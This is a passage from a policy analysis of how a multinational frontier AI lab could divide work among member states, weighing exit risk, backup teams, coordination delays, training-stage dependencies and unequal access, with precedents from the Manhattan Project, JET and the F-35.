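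A notice period works best when a member chooses to leave. The treaty could require 12 months' notice, and the lab could keep the deposit of any member that gives less. Fable 5's users got no notice, so a lab can't rely on a notice period if a host state issues a security order.

A lab can replace a lost site's computing power only if it has spare capacity elsewhere. Without it, if three countries each host a third of the chips, losing one site extends a six-month training run to nine months, provided the software can spread the run across the remaining sites. The lab also needs recent checkpoints at more than one site, or it will have to repeat months of work. But each additional site that stores checkpoints gives another host access to the weights.

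### When backup teams pay

If each of the lab's five members has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all five stay for five years is 0.95^(5×5), or about 28%. The chance of at least one exit is therefore about 72%. Anyone planning a five-year lab should expect to lose a member, even though each one is very likely to stay in any given year.

The average number of exits is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 a year. If an exit halts a modular lab for 12 months, or for three months when it has backup teams, the backups save nine months per exit:

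0.25 × (12 − 3) = 2.25 months a year

Backup teams also use staff time in years when nobody leaves. If they take up 10% of the staff, the lab loses about 1.2 months of work a year, and the net gain is about one month. If each member has a yearly exit chance of p, backups save more work than they use when 5 × p × 9 is greater than 1.2, that is, when p is above about 2.7%.

That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, as this illustrative table shows.

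| Assumption changed | Yearly exit chance per member above which backups pay |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| An exit without backups halts the lab for 24 months | 1.1% |
| An exit without backups halts the lab for only 6 months | 8% |
| An exit with backups still halts the lab for 6 months | 4% |
| Backups take up 20% of the staff | 5.3% |

The lab can back up only some of its five stages. If the work is divided evenly, each backup takes 0.24 months a year. By the audit's figures, losing the evaluation staff halts the lab for one month, so even a perfect backup would save only 0.05 months a year on average. A perfect backup for data would save 0.1 months. Backing up only training systems, pretraining and post-training would save up to 1.3 months a year for 0.72 months of work, while backing up all five stages would save up to 1.45 months for 1.2 months of work.

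The calculation simplifies by assuming that the lab finds a new member after each exit, that every member is equally likely to leave and that a tenth of the staff does a tenth of the work. It also ignores the extra leakage from teaching secrets to a second member. Allies may leave together, which wouldn't change the average number of exits but might remove a stage's owner and its backup at the same time. Averaging also counts 12 lost months in one year the same as a slightly slower pace over many years, although a frontier lab that stands still for a year may never catch up. A lab that fears this should keep backups even somewhat below the threshold.

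The calculation also leaves out the data centre, which is the larger problem for mixed teams. If an exit takes 20% of a mixed lab's staff and replacing them takes a year, the lab loses 2.4 months of work. If B leaves, the lab must also replace the data centre, and it loses 18 months. The average loss is then 0.05 × (4 × 2.4 + 18), or about 1.4 months a year, and B's possible exit accounts for about two thirds of it. A second site that cut the loss from B's exit to three months would save an average of 0.75 months a year, so a mixed lab should fund a second site before more backup staff.

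## Counting the cost of coordination

A second data centre protects the lab if the first host leaves, but people in two places then have to work together every day. This coordination takes a little time from almost every task, even though exits may be years apart.

### Where the time goes

Suppose the staff who train the model to write code notice that it keeps failing at one kind of problem and suspect a gap in the data. With national modules, a researcher at D writes to A. Somebody at A has to find the right person to answer, who then has to understand a question about work they have never seen. If the data needs to change, A prepares a new delivery and C tests it against the handover contract. Each step may take only an hour or two, but the request can wait for days between steps.

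In a mixed lab, a researcher with a question about data may find the right specialist down the corridor within minutes, but may not be allowed to open the file that contains the answer. Either the lab vets the researcher for the restricted compartment that holds the file, or someone with access writes a summary and a reviewer checks it. Vetting can take weeks, so the lab should do most of it at hiring. Researchers will keep requesting summaries for as long as the lab exists.

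Mixed teams have this advantage only if they work in one place. A mixed team spread over five countries would have to wait both for distant colleagues and for permission.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect RAND's first two security levels to impose a minimal burden and level 3 to start noticeably constraining daily work. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They call this particularly challenging for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. They don't estimate the delay in days, so a lab would have to measure its own.

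### Conway's law

Conway's law, named after the programmer Melvin Conway, holds that the structure of a system tends to copy the way its builders communicate. If two teams rarely talk, they tend to build two parts with a simple connection between them, even if another design would work better. In a modular lab, D might use post-training to patch a weakness that A could fix more easily in the data, because D can do it without asking anyone. In a mixed lab, people will probably combine ideas from the compartments they can open and overlook the others.

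Herbsleb and Grinter, of Lucent's Bell Laboratories, studied a software project that several sites built together. They reasoned that if code mirrors the organisation, splitting the organisation across time zones, cultures and languages should make the parts of the software hard to assemble. Assembly was indeed the most difficult part of the project, largely because informal communication between the sites had broken down.

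### How much the stages depend on one another

This matters because experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a team can't do good work on one stage without knowing much about the others, at least for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated their own maths problems, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. They could present the same calculation as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. Their models were small, with 100 million parameters, and were trained on 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

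One type of story was common in the pretraining text, in problems with two to 20 operations. The other was rare and appeared only in problems with two operations. Zhang and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems of all difficulties, split evenly between the two types. They counted a success if the model got both the steps and the answer right at least once in 128 attempts.

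When the rare stories made up 0.1% of the pretraining text or less, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skill to them. At 1% it worked, even for problems with 20 operations. In the five-member lab, A would choose that percentage, C would train on the resulting text, and D would discover the effect, perhaps months later. D's staff would know only that their method had failed, and more reinforcement learning might not help.

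The same experiments covered mid-training, a step between pretraining and post-training in which the model keeps predicting text, but from a narrower and usually better selection. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The best split gave most of the compute to mid-training for problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, and more to reinforcement learning for the hardest ones. In a modular lab, no single module is the natural owner of mid-training, because it uses A's data and C's methods to prepare the model for D.

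Larger models show a similar dependence. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. For some models, worked reasoning problems made up a fifth of the training mix. These models ended up 19% better on average than one pretrained without such problems. Later training on examples, even on a larger number of them, didn't fully close the gap.

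They also found a benefit that a handover test could miss. Adding a small set of high-quality problems to a large and varied one barely changed the model's scores after pretraining, but added 4% after the model had trained on worked examples. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *OctoThinker*. They applied one reinforcement-learning recipe to two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Qwen improved substantially, while Llama gained little and often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. After extra mid-training, Llama models performed about as well as Qwen models of the same size. More mid-training improved the results after reinforcement learning, but standard tests before reinforcement learning often didn't show the gain.

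This is a problem for the handover contract, because a small model trained on a sample of A's data may score well even if the data won't suit D. A better test would add a short round of D's post-training, but then three members have to cooperate on a handover between two. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly suggests that developers choose mid-training data for the skills post-training will need, and not only for the best scores before it.

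The best division of computing between stages may also change. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on human chess games and then chess puzzles. For one of their smallest models, the best share of computing for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total computing budget grew. If a treaty gave C and D fixed shares, a growing lab would soon have to renegotiate them.

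Shen and colleagues predicted a model's performance after reinforcement learning from its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. This might make coordination easier, because C could report this loss without revealing its methods. But their models all learned from the same kind of chess games, so the loss may predict performance less well when A changes what is in the data.

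D also doesn't need to wait for pretraining to finish. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) saved copies of a model during a run of 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to each. After 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on primary-school maths from about 2% to 18%, although some of the early attempts failed. On competition problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning more than quadrupling the model's size did. If D ran such trials on early checkpoints, it could tell A what was missing while there was still time to change the data. But D would then hold more checkpoints, which would add to exit leakage.

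All these models are far smaller than a frontier model, and most of the tasks are maths or chess. None of the experiments divided the work between organisations. But they show why D will often need to know what A and C did, and how late D may learn that something is missing.

### What happens when work crosses sites

Herbsleb and Mockus (2003), in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, measured how long software changes took in two departments of Lucent, an American telecoms company. For every change recorded from July 1997 to July 1999, they counted the days from the first edit to the last.

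| Department | Sites | Changes | Average time at one site | Average time across sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Britain, Germany and two in India | 2,227 | About 5 days | 12.7 days |
| B | United States and Ireland | 4,974 | About 7 days | 18 days |

In both departments, changes involving more than one site took about two and a half times as long as changes made at a single site. Language differences probably weren't the main reason, since the American and Irish sites had the same ratio as the others.

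Herbsleb and Mockus found that cross-site changes took longer mainly because they involved more people. Once they allowed for the number of people, the size of the change and how many parts of the software it touched, working across sites made no significant difference to how long it took. The cross-site changes weren't larger than the others, but some may have been harder in ways the records didn't show, and a hard problem can draw in both more people and more sites.

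A survey in the first department suggests why more people get involved. Staff dealt with about 16 colleagues a week at their own site and five elsewhere, and found it harder to work out whom to contact at other sites. They waited for information or a decision about twice a month both within their site and across sites, but the waits lasted 2.4 days across sites and 0.9 days within one. Staff reported no more disagreement about priorities with distant colleagues than with local ones. They claimed to help distant colleagues with heavy workloads as much as local ones, but felt they received less help from distant colleagues in return.

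For the five-member lab, this suggests having fewer people handle each request. A could name one engineer to answer D's questions about data, with the authority to order small changes. That engineer would learn a lot about post-training, so the lab should include that knowledge in A's coverage.

Mixed teams also need to sit close together. Herbsleb and Mockus cite earlier research in which engineers with offices 30 metres apart talked almost as rarely as engineers miles apart. A mixed lab that puts each compartment in its own building would lose much of the benefit of sharing a campus.

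The Lucent figures are more than 25 years old, and communication tools have improved. In at least one later global software team with newer tools and processes, distance did not slow communication. But members of a modular lab might wait longer than Lucent's teams did, because they would hide their methods from each other. All but one of the sites studied belonged to Lucent, and the exception, an Indian contractor, took part in projects much as the others did. The lab should use 2.5 only as a starting assumption and replace it with its own measurements.

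### Costs that come from having several countries

A company with two campuses in one country would also lose time between them, so the lab shouldn't blame every delay on its international structure. It can separate the two effects if a member has more than one site. If work between two of A's sites takes twice as long as work at one, and similar work between A and C takes three times as long, the border accounts for only the increase from two to three times.

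Some of that increase would come from secrecy and contracts, and some from politics. Abecassis and colleagues warn that lengthy consensus processes have held back some earlier multinational projects. They want the member states to oversee appointed managers who can act without seeking the states' approval each time. They list CERN, Airbus and the fusion project ITER among their precedents, but think any such model would need significant changes to keep up with AI. Either way of dividing the work would suffer if five governments had to approve every large training run.

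A late delivery may also have nothing to do with the division of work. Zvezda was late mainly because Russia was short of money, and a national project with the same budget problems could have been just as late.

### Comparing the designs

The effect on average task time is simple to calculate. If a share s of tasks takes k times as long as usual, the average rises by:

s × (k − 1)

If 20% of tasks in the modular lab cross sites and take 2.5 times as long, the average task time rises by 0.2 × 1.5, or 30%. If the mixed teams share one site and 10% of their tasks need vetting, which doubles the time those tasks take, their average rises by 0.1 × 1, or 10%. The two designs are equally slow when 30% of tasks in the mixed lab need vetting.

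That break-even point moves a good deal with the assumptions, as this illustrative table shows.

| Assumption changed | Extra time with modules | Extra time with mixed teams | Share of vetted tasks at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Only 10% of modular tasks cross sites | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Crossing sites takes only 1.5 times as long | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vetting makes a task take four times as long | 30% | 30% | 10% |

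A modular lab can reduce its losses by moving module boundaries so that fewer tasks cross them, or by putting several modules on one campus. A mixed lab can reduce its losses by deciding in advance which kinds of summary need no review. If the mixed teams were also spread over several sites, and 20% of their tasks crossed between sites, they would lose about 40% and have no advantage in speed.

Averages can hide longer delays when many tasks run at once. Suppose ten tasks normally take a week each, and the next step can't begin until all ten are done. In the modular lab, the chance that at least one crosses sites is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, so the ten take about 2.3 weeks on average. In the mixed lab, the chance that at least one needs vetting is 65%, and they take about 1.7 weeks. Even if every task needed vetting, the mixed lab would finish in two weeks. For work of this kind, shortening the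 longest waits helps more than reducing the number of short ones.

The cost of a delay also depends on what is waiting. An engineer waiting for a reply can usually do something else, but a cluster waiting for a dataset may sit idle. The leading cluster of 2025 cost about $3 billion by Abecassis and colleagues' estimate. If it lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $1.6 million, before counting electricity or staff. The lab should therefore prioritize requests that are holding up a large run and keep smaller experiments ready to fill the gaps.

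Waiting will matter more as AI agents speed up the work, so a lab that buys better agents without speeding up its approvals will get much less from them than it expects. Suppose a task takes five days, crossing sites adds 7.5 days and vetting adds five. These are the same ratios as before, so the average task takes 6.5 days in the modular lab and 5.5 in the mixed one. If agents cut the work to one day but people still answer requests at the old speed, the averages fall to 2.5 and 1.5 days. Waiting then takes up 60% of the average task time in the modular lab and a third in the mixed one.

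### Adding members

More members bring more money, but also more people who have to agree. Five members form ten pairs and ten members form 45. Not every pair needs to work together, so coordination work may grow more slowly than the number of pairs.

Suppose the total cost of development rises with the square root of the number of members. Five members would then together spend about 2.2 times what one state would spend alone, and each would pay about 45% of the cost of a national project. Ten members would together spend about 3.2 times what one state would, and each would pay about 32%. Every member would still save money, but would pay much more than the 20% or 10% it would owe if the total cost stayed the same as for a national project.

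The square root is an assumption, and the Lucent results give a reason to distrust any formula based only on the number of members. Those changes took longer because they involved more people. A lab with two members that constantly need each other's approval could lose more time than a lab with ten that rarely do. A new member that joins existing teams on an existing site may add little delay, but one that insists on its own stage and site creates a new set of handovers.

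## Handling unequal access among members

Each new member also needs a level of access, and neither design gives every member the same level. A limit on access creates ranks when it applies to some members and not to others. In the paired version of mixed teams, every member knows only 20 of the 50 compartments, so none ranks below another.

### How each design creates ranks

In mixed teams, rank depends mostly on rules about nationality. Export law may bar E's nationals from the technical details of the chips, and RAND's highest security level admits only people cleared by one country. Each restriction may be reasonable, but together they shape careers. Someone who has never had access to the pretraining compartments can't lead pretraining, so after a few years the heads of the stages come from the members whose nationals face the fewest restrictions. Those heads then choose the projects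 and recommend people for promotion.

Dividing the lab into national modules puts some member states above others. Although every owner has the same coverage, C holds the base checkpoint, while A prepares data and may receive nothing until the model is finished. After five years, C has engineers who can pretrain a frontier model, while A's engineers are good at filtering text. A researcher from A who wants to learn pretraining cannot do so inside the lab.

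In a lab divided by national module, governments negotiate the modules' ranks once, and most staff then work among compatriots with the same access. In a mixed team, someone who can't open a file may sit next to someone who can, so people easily notice even a small inequality.

### A plan for deliberate inequality

Founders might openly choose unequal terms because the most powerful state won't join on equal ones. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, makes this case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The note's model is Intelsat, the international project behind the first global satellite communications network.

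The United States would hold 52% of the shares, with votes proportional to shares. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together hold 15%. Countries that agree not to train their own frontier models would receive 10%. Other states and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what limits to place on the principles that guide its behaviour.

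The requirement for founders' agreement is the more important protection. If only the founders held voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 67, or 78% of the votes, and would reach two thirds alone. It would still need five of the other eight founders to agree, so any four founders could block a major decision. The United States could block one by itself, because the others could not reach two thirds of the votes without it.

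The main reason for this arrangement is feasibility. Forethought assumes that no such project can work without the United States, and that Washington would refuse a smaller share. Speed is another reason. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), giving other countries influence over a few decisions brings most of the benefits of an international project, with less risk of getting stuck in bureaucracy. A small group of founders is also better for security, because five of them already share sensitive intelligence and every additional participant makes secrets harder to protect.

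A company would develop the models under contract. The list of major decisions doesn't include who may work on which stage or open which files. Unless the founders added access to the list, the United States could set the rules for other members' nationals by simple majority.

One objection is that the project would lack legitimacy. Forethought concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and "unjust to most of the world's population", but replies that the likely alternative is a single country making every decision. This reply is much weaker for a lab without the United States, such as EFAI or Leicht's project, because no founder could plausibly claim that the others must accept its control or have nothing.

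Another objection is that the other members would become permanently dependent. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a temporary arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Until then, half the computing would be outside the United States, each founder's leaders could shut down the data centres, and unlocking the weights would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. But a footnote acknowledges that Washington might reject the shutdown switches, and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The author has become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it.

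These safeguards cover the chips and the weights, but only the contractor's staff know the training recipe. If the other founders' nationals never learn it, their governments will negotiate the permanent terms without being able to build a model themselves. Reserving a minimum number of places in every stage for nationals of several founders, as mixed teams do, would give those governments a stronger position by the time the temporary terms end.

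### Britain and the Manhattan Project

In December 1942 James Conant, a senior American science official, gave his colleague Vannevar Bush a list of reasons to drop Britain from most of the atomic bomb project. According to *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, his view was essentially that the United States didn't really need the British. Conant also thought it would be hard to share all the science while restricting what the British learned about development, because the line between research and development was unclear. A mixed team would have the same difficulty if it opened research compartments to everyone and engineering compartments to only a few members.

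Britain wanted to share in American atomic research, and the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943 promised "full and effective collaboration". It also required each country to get the other's consent before using a bomb or passing information to anyone else. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), this was the third time Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that the United States would share its research, so their earlier promises had evidently not settled the matter.

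In return, Britain accepted that any postwar industrial or commercial advantages would depend on terms still to be specified, because the United States carried the heavy burden of production. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the American official Arneson, quotes the clause. Britain's access also remained partial, since its scientists at Los Alamos never joined the plutonium groups.

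Congress did not learn of the agreement until 1947. By then, as Brown explains, it had passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made sharing restricted data punishable by death and, in the American view, replaced the wartime agreements. The founders of a joint lab should therefore put access rights in a treaty that their parliaments ratify. A later parliament could still break the treaty, but it would do so knowingly.

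### Unequal pay at the Joint European Torus

The European Community and its partners set up the Joint European Torus (JET), a nuclear fusion experiment at Culham in England, in 1978. The host, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), kept its staff at JET on its own pay scales, while the European Commission employed staff from the other members on European terms. British staff on UKAEA contracts earned only about half as much as their non-British colleagues, according to Physics World's *British workers at JET accept pay deal* (1999).

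The British staff wanted the Commission to employ them too, and took it to court. In 1987 the European Court of Justice accepted that the rules treated staff differently according to which member had sent them, but upheld the rules because JET was a temporary research project and the UKAEA had special responsibilities as host. The Court of First Instance recounts this history in a later judgment, *Eagle and Others v Commission* (2004).

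Complaints continued after the ruling. Hansard (1987), the record of British parliamentary debates, reports Lord Beswick's claim that the pay gap was lowering morale. The minister replied that the court had upheld the system and that UKAEA staff had a right to return to their old employer. He also agreed with another peer that multinational organisations normally pay different nationalities different rates.

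In 1996 the Court of First Instance ruled the other way. The members had extended JET well beyond its original 12 years. The UKAEA played a smaller part in running it and no longer objected to its staff leaving for the Commission, and the dispute was disrupting the work. The court also noted that everyone on the project team worked under the same director and earned promotion on merit, whoever their nominal employer was. But it awarded no damages, because it did not consider the breach serious enough.

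A deadline finally led to a settlement. JET was due to close at the end of 1999 unless all 16 participating countries signed an extension, and some said they would refuse if the court case made no progress, according to Physics World's *Dispute threatens JET extension* (1999). That July, most of the 217 British workers voted to accept a £16 million offer, worth between £70,000 and £100,000 each. In 1998, the members had already changed the rules so that home organisations would send new staff on home pay plus an allowance.

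That still left out people who worked at JET through outside companies. They made up 37% of staff in 1986 and 48% in 1998. In 2004 the court found that 13 of them had done work equivalent to the project team's and had suffered long-term discrimination. In 2007 it awarded almost £30 million to more than 100 contract workers, according to Monckton Chambers' *£30m Damages against the Commission* (2007), a notice from the claimants' barristers. A joint lab could make the same mistake by treating all members' nationals equally while relying on contractors with fewer rights.

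JET's staff were arguing about pay, which is easier to equalise than access to a sensitive file. But the two rulings show how a good reason for unequal treatment can stop being valid. The argument that JET was temporary became weaker every time the members extended the project.

### Britain and the F-35's software

The United States refused to give Britain the source code for the F-35 fighter, even though Britain was the programme's only top-level foreign partner. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010), written at a British university, describes the dispute. Britain wanted the code so that it could repair and upgrade its aircraft without depending on an American maintenance team, while the United States wanted to protect its most advanced military technology.

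In March 2006 the British minister for defence procurement, Lord Drayson, told Congress that he could not sign up to the next phase without the information Britain needed. Australia took the same position. According to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*, a manager at Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, replied that the issue was more emotional than factual. He admitted that licensing was cumbersome but said that no partner's company had struggled to do its assigned work because of the restrictions. That may have been true, but Britain was asking for control over the finished aircraft. In a modular lab, D could have the same complaint if C's service let D do post-training well but not run the model independently.

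Tony Blair thought he had an agreement with George W. Bush in May 2006, but the argument continued until December. FlightGlobal reported that a parliamentary committee urged the government to prepare an alternative aircraft if the assurances didn't arrive by the end of the year, and that Drayson signed on 12 December, saying he had received the necessary assurances.

Three years later the programme office announced that no partner would receive the source code. A central facility would change the software and send out updates. The British defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed for now and expected to receive the rest. Evidence published by the UK Parliament describes a laboratory in the United States where Britain and Australia can create their own mission data and electronic warfare files. They have more freedom to do this than Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, which have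 a separate laboratory.

Answering for the British government in *F-35 Aircraft*, Coaker (2026) claims that Britain has operational sovereignty over its F-35s. Britain obtained the ability to do certain jobs and a higher rank than most partners, but not the code itself. That may be a reasonable compromise for an AI lab as well, though a laboratory on American soil also gives the United States a way to cut off access.

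### How resentment spreads

Resentment can first slow the help that teams give one another. One Lockheed employee, quoted by Moore and colleagues, complained that even unclassified exchanges needed Washington's approval and that staff worked under the threat of prison. Saying nothing is safer in those conditions. People who feel distrusted may also stop volunteering what they know, and access logs would not record that.

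They may then leave. JET had filled only 383 of the 470 posts budgeted for its project team in 1989, although pay may not have been the reason. A joint AI lab would be competing with companies that pay well and don't restrict researchers by nationality in the same way, and its most employable people would probably leave first.

Resentment can also weaken loyalty. By the logic of Baldwin and Henkel's model, someone who expects never to be promoted would need higher pay to stay. People can also leak a restricted file to help a coworker when they think the restriction is unfair. It is unknown how much either effect would raise the risk in a joint lab.

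Finally, a member's government may decide to leave. Britain's threats over the F-35 were about access, and several other partners made similar threats. This creates a trade-off with leakage, because a restriction reduces what a member would take but may make it more likely to go:

expected leakage per year = yearly chance of leaving × coverage

The table uses invented figures for one member.

| Coverage | Yearly chance of leaving | Expected leakage per year, as a share of all compartments |
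|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 15% | 3% |

Halving a member's coverage therefore reduces expected leakage only if it less than doubles the member's chance of leaving. If one member's yearly chance of leaving rose from 5% to 15% and the other four stayed at 5%, the chance that at least one member leaves within five years would rise from 72% to 84%.

If the member with the least access leaves, the lab may lose a fifth of its budget, and that member's allies may leave too. The other members may still be tempted to ignore its complaints, because its staff will often be the easiest for the lab to replace.

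### What founders can do

Founders first have to decide whether to base access on role or nationality. Basing it on role is easier to defend, because a person can change roles. But if a role requires a clearance that only one member country issues, access still depends on nationality, even if the job description never mentions it. The lab should check who could realistically qualify for each role before it calls the system neutral.

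It should then give a reason for every refusal, since different reasons call for different responses.

| Reason for refusal | Who can change it | What the lab can offer meanwhile | When to review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task doesn't require the file | Team leader | A summary | When the task changes |
| The member has reached its cap | The members, by vote | A post of equal grade elsewhere | When the lab revises the compartments' values |
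| Export law bars that nationality | The state that made the law | Unrestricted work and a licence application | When the licence or the law changes |
| The person failed vetting | An appeal panel | Work on open material | After a year |

The lab can publish the number of refusals in each category without revealing what the compartments contain. Published reasons are also easier to test later. The court could overturn JET's pay system in 1996 because the earlier ruling had set out the circumstances that justified the system, and those had changed.

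A panel of people from members other than the applicant's and the one that refused access should hear appeals. The panel needs clearance to see the compartment, or it will be relying on the official whose decision it is reviewing. It also needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days. British staff at JET fought their case for about two decades, longer than most people would spend at an AI lab. The panel can't overrule export law, but it could order the lab to apply for a licence or find the applicant an equivalent post.

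The conditions for fuller access should be ones that people can meet, such as completing vetting and a year of supervised work. In a lab divided into modules, people could earn this access by working on the backup teams. If A has the least prestigious stage, it could have first claim on providing the second team for pretraining, provided that the cap leaves room for this. Its staff would gain the experience they lack, and the lab would be protected if C left.

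Restrictions should also expire unless the members vote every two years to renew them, so that supporters have to explain why a restriction is still needed. Renewal should require a supermajority, or the members that benefit from the unequal access could keep renewing the restrictions by themselves. Restrictions required by law should be exempt, because an expiry date in the lab's rules wouldn't make access legal.

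Some inequalities will last, but the lab could compensate disadvantaged members with extra votes on deployment or more computing time on the finished model. F-35 partners other than Britain and Australia cared more about industrial work than about technology. Turkey was ready to sign after agreeing a package worth $4.2 billion, while Norway held out for a better offer. But compensation can make dependence easier to accept without reducing it. A promise that members can use the model is also worth little if the host can cut off foreigners overnight, as the United States did with Fable 5, so the lab should back the promise with a copy of the weights in escrow.

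### Warning signs

The lab should count refusals by nationality but compare refusal rates only for similar requests. Suppose it refuses 5% of requests for routine compartments and 30% of those for sensitive ones, whoever asks. If nationals of country A make 80 sensitive requests and 20 routine ones, and nationals of country B make 20 sensitive requests and 80 routine ones, the lab refuses 25 requests from A's nationals and 10 from B's. A's government may see discrimination in those totals although the lab treated both groups alike.

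Members' refusal rates can also differ by chance. If the lab normally refuses 10% of comparable requests, a member that makes 100 of them has about a 1% chance of 18 or more refusals. If five members each make 100 requests, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will have that many refusals. Such a result justifies reviewing the individual decisions, but doesn't prove bias.

A low refusal rate doesn't prove that access is fair either. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.8% of licences for defence trade between the United States and Britain were approved, yet the two governments argued for years about one aircraft's software. The lab should weight each refusal by how much the compartment matters. It should also watch for a fall in requests, since people who expect a refusal stop asking.

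Resignations and promotions by nationality are slower to show a problem, because a member with 100 staff may lose only a handful a year. Exit interviews can help explain small numbers if someone from outside the departing person's team conducts them. Managers should also notice when staff start routing questions through compatriots instead of the responsible colleague, or when one member's nationals stop attending meetings they are free to join.

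A member government may also signal that it could leave by asking for shorter notice periods, delaying its payments or starting to fund a national version of a stage it can't see. Britain's MPs recommended an alternative to the F-35 while their government was still negotiating, and a member of a joint lab could likewise prepare to leave long before it decides to.

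## Choosing a design and combining the two

By the time a member is visibly preparing to leave, its people already know whatever the lab has let them learn. The founders therefore have to choose a design when they can only guess which members might leave. They should first decide what they can tolerate losing, because a government that starts with a favourite design will tend to conclude that the design passes every test.

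### From four tests to a decision

The members first identify which of them are most likely to leave. Ministers will be reluctant to do this openly, so each government could privately estimate every other member's yearly chance of leaving and send the figures to a neutral person, who would circulate only the averages. EFAI's advisory committee might be a suitable body for this, since Libnanews reports that its researchers and entrepreneurs sit in a personal capacity. The members should use the estimates to help decide who hosts the data centre and to make sure that no member likely to leave is the only one that knows a compartment. The lab should be slower to cut such a member's access, because losing access could push it to leave.

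Next, the members rank the compartments by value. If five of the 50 are worth as much as the other 45 together, the lab can concentrate on protecting those five, but protecting a few achieves little if all are worth about the same.

Then they set limits on coverage and stoppage. The highest tolerable coverage depends on the lead the lab wants over a member that has left. In the earlier illustration, a departing member with one team per stage needed six months to fill its gaps if it knew four compartments in every stage, and eight months if it knew two. The longest tolerable stoppage depends on how fast competitors improve. At the rate of progress in the RAND study, a lab that stops for eight months will need twice as much computing as its competitors when it restarts.

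Suppose the members choose a cap of 45% and a maximum stoppage of three months. The cap is feasible because five members can provide two holders for every compartment with an average coverage of 40%. The stoppage limit is not feasible with one data centre, which would take 18 months to replace. Rearranging the staff will not change that, so the members have to pay for a second site or accept a longer stoppage.

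With a cap of 30%, the lab could have two holders for only half of its compartments and one for the rest. It could put the single holders where replacements are quickest, mostly in data and evaluation. Or it could admit two more members, which would lower the minimum coverage to 29%. The members should choose a design only after this check.

### Four designs compared

The table measures the effects of both waiting and exits in months of work lost per year. For example, if tasks take 30% longer, the lab finishes in 12 months what would otherwise take 9.2, so it loses 2.8 months. The figures are illustrative and assume a 5% yearly exit chance per member, one data centre, and mixed teams that share a campus. "Paired" mixed teams have two holders for every compartment, as described earlier.

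| Design | Coverage | Holding count | Months lost to waiting | Months lost to exits | Likeliest grievance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure modules | 20% | 1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | A's engineers never learn pretraining |
| Mixed teams without limits | 88% | 4.4 on average | 1.1 | 1.4 | Export law still excludes some nationals |
| Paired mixed teams | 40% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | Colleagues at neighbouring desks can open different files |
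| Paired mixed teams with five closed compartments | 36% | 2, apart from the closed compartments | 2.4 | 1.4 | Members pay for work their nominees can't see |

The table's last column is a judgement, as are the shares of tasks that need vetting (10% without limits, 20% with pairs and 25% with closed compartments). The table leaves out files, which the lab has to list separately.

Pairing adds 0.9 months of delay a year compared with unlimited mixing but more than halves what a leaver knows, so it looks worthwhile. Closing five compartments adds another 0.4 months. If those five are worth as much as all the others together, closing them cuts the share of the lab's value that a member's nominees know from 40% to 20%. If they are worth no more than average, the extra delay is hard to justify.

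For the five-member lab, paired mixed teams are the best starting point, provided the members agree on one campus and pay for a second data centre in another country. The second site would cut the average loss from exits to about 0.6 months a year. The members will have to judge for themselves how much delay to accept in exchange for less leakage.

### Joint pretraining and national post-training

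In this combination, mixed teams prepare the data, run the machines and pretrain the model. Each member country then takes a copy of the base checkpoint and does its own post-training and evaluation. Abecassis and colleagues propose pooled pretraining, which is a step towards this arrangement, and note that separate facilities can handle work such as specialised fine-tuning.

An article in the Taipei Times (2025) describes a more open version, an "Airbus for AI" that would pretrain base models and give them away. Participating labs and firms could then move up to 70% of their pretraining money to post-training, distribution and specific uses. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* also uses the aircraft maker Airbus as a precedent. If the lab published its base models, nobody would need to steal them. But states could use them without joining, and the lab couldn't recall a model that turned out to be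 dangerous.

If the lab shares its models only with its members, it sends each one the base checkpoint, the software to run and alter it, and enough information about the training data's sources to check whether test questions leaked into the data. The members send back requests for data and reports of faults that post-training couldn't repair. They don't have to share their scoring rules, worked examples or finished models.

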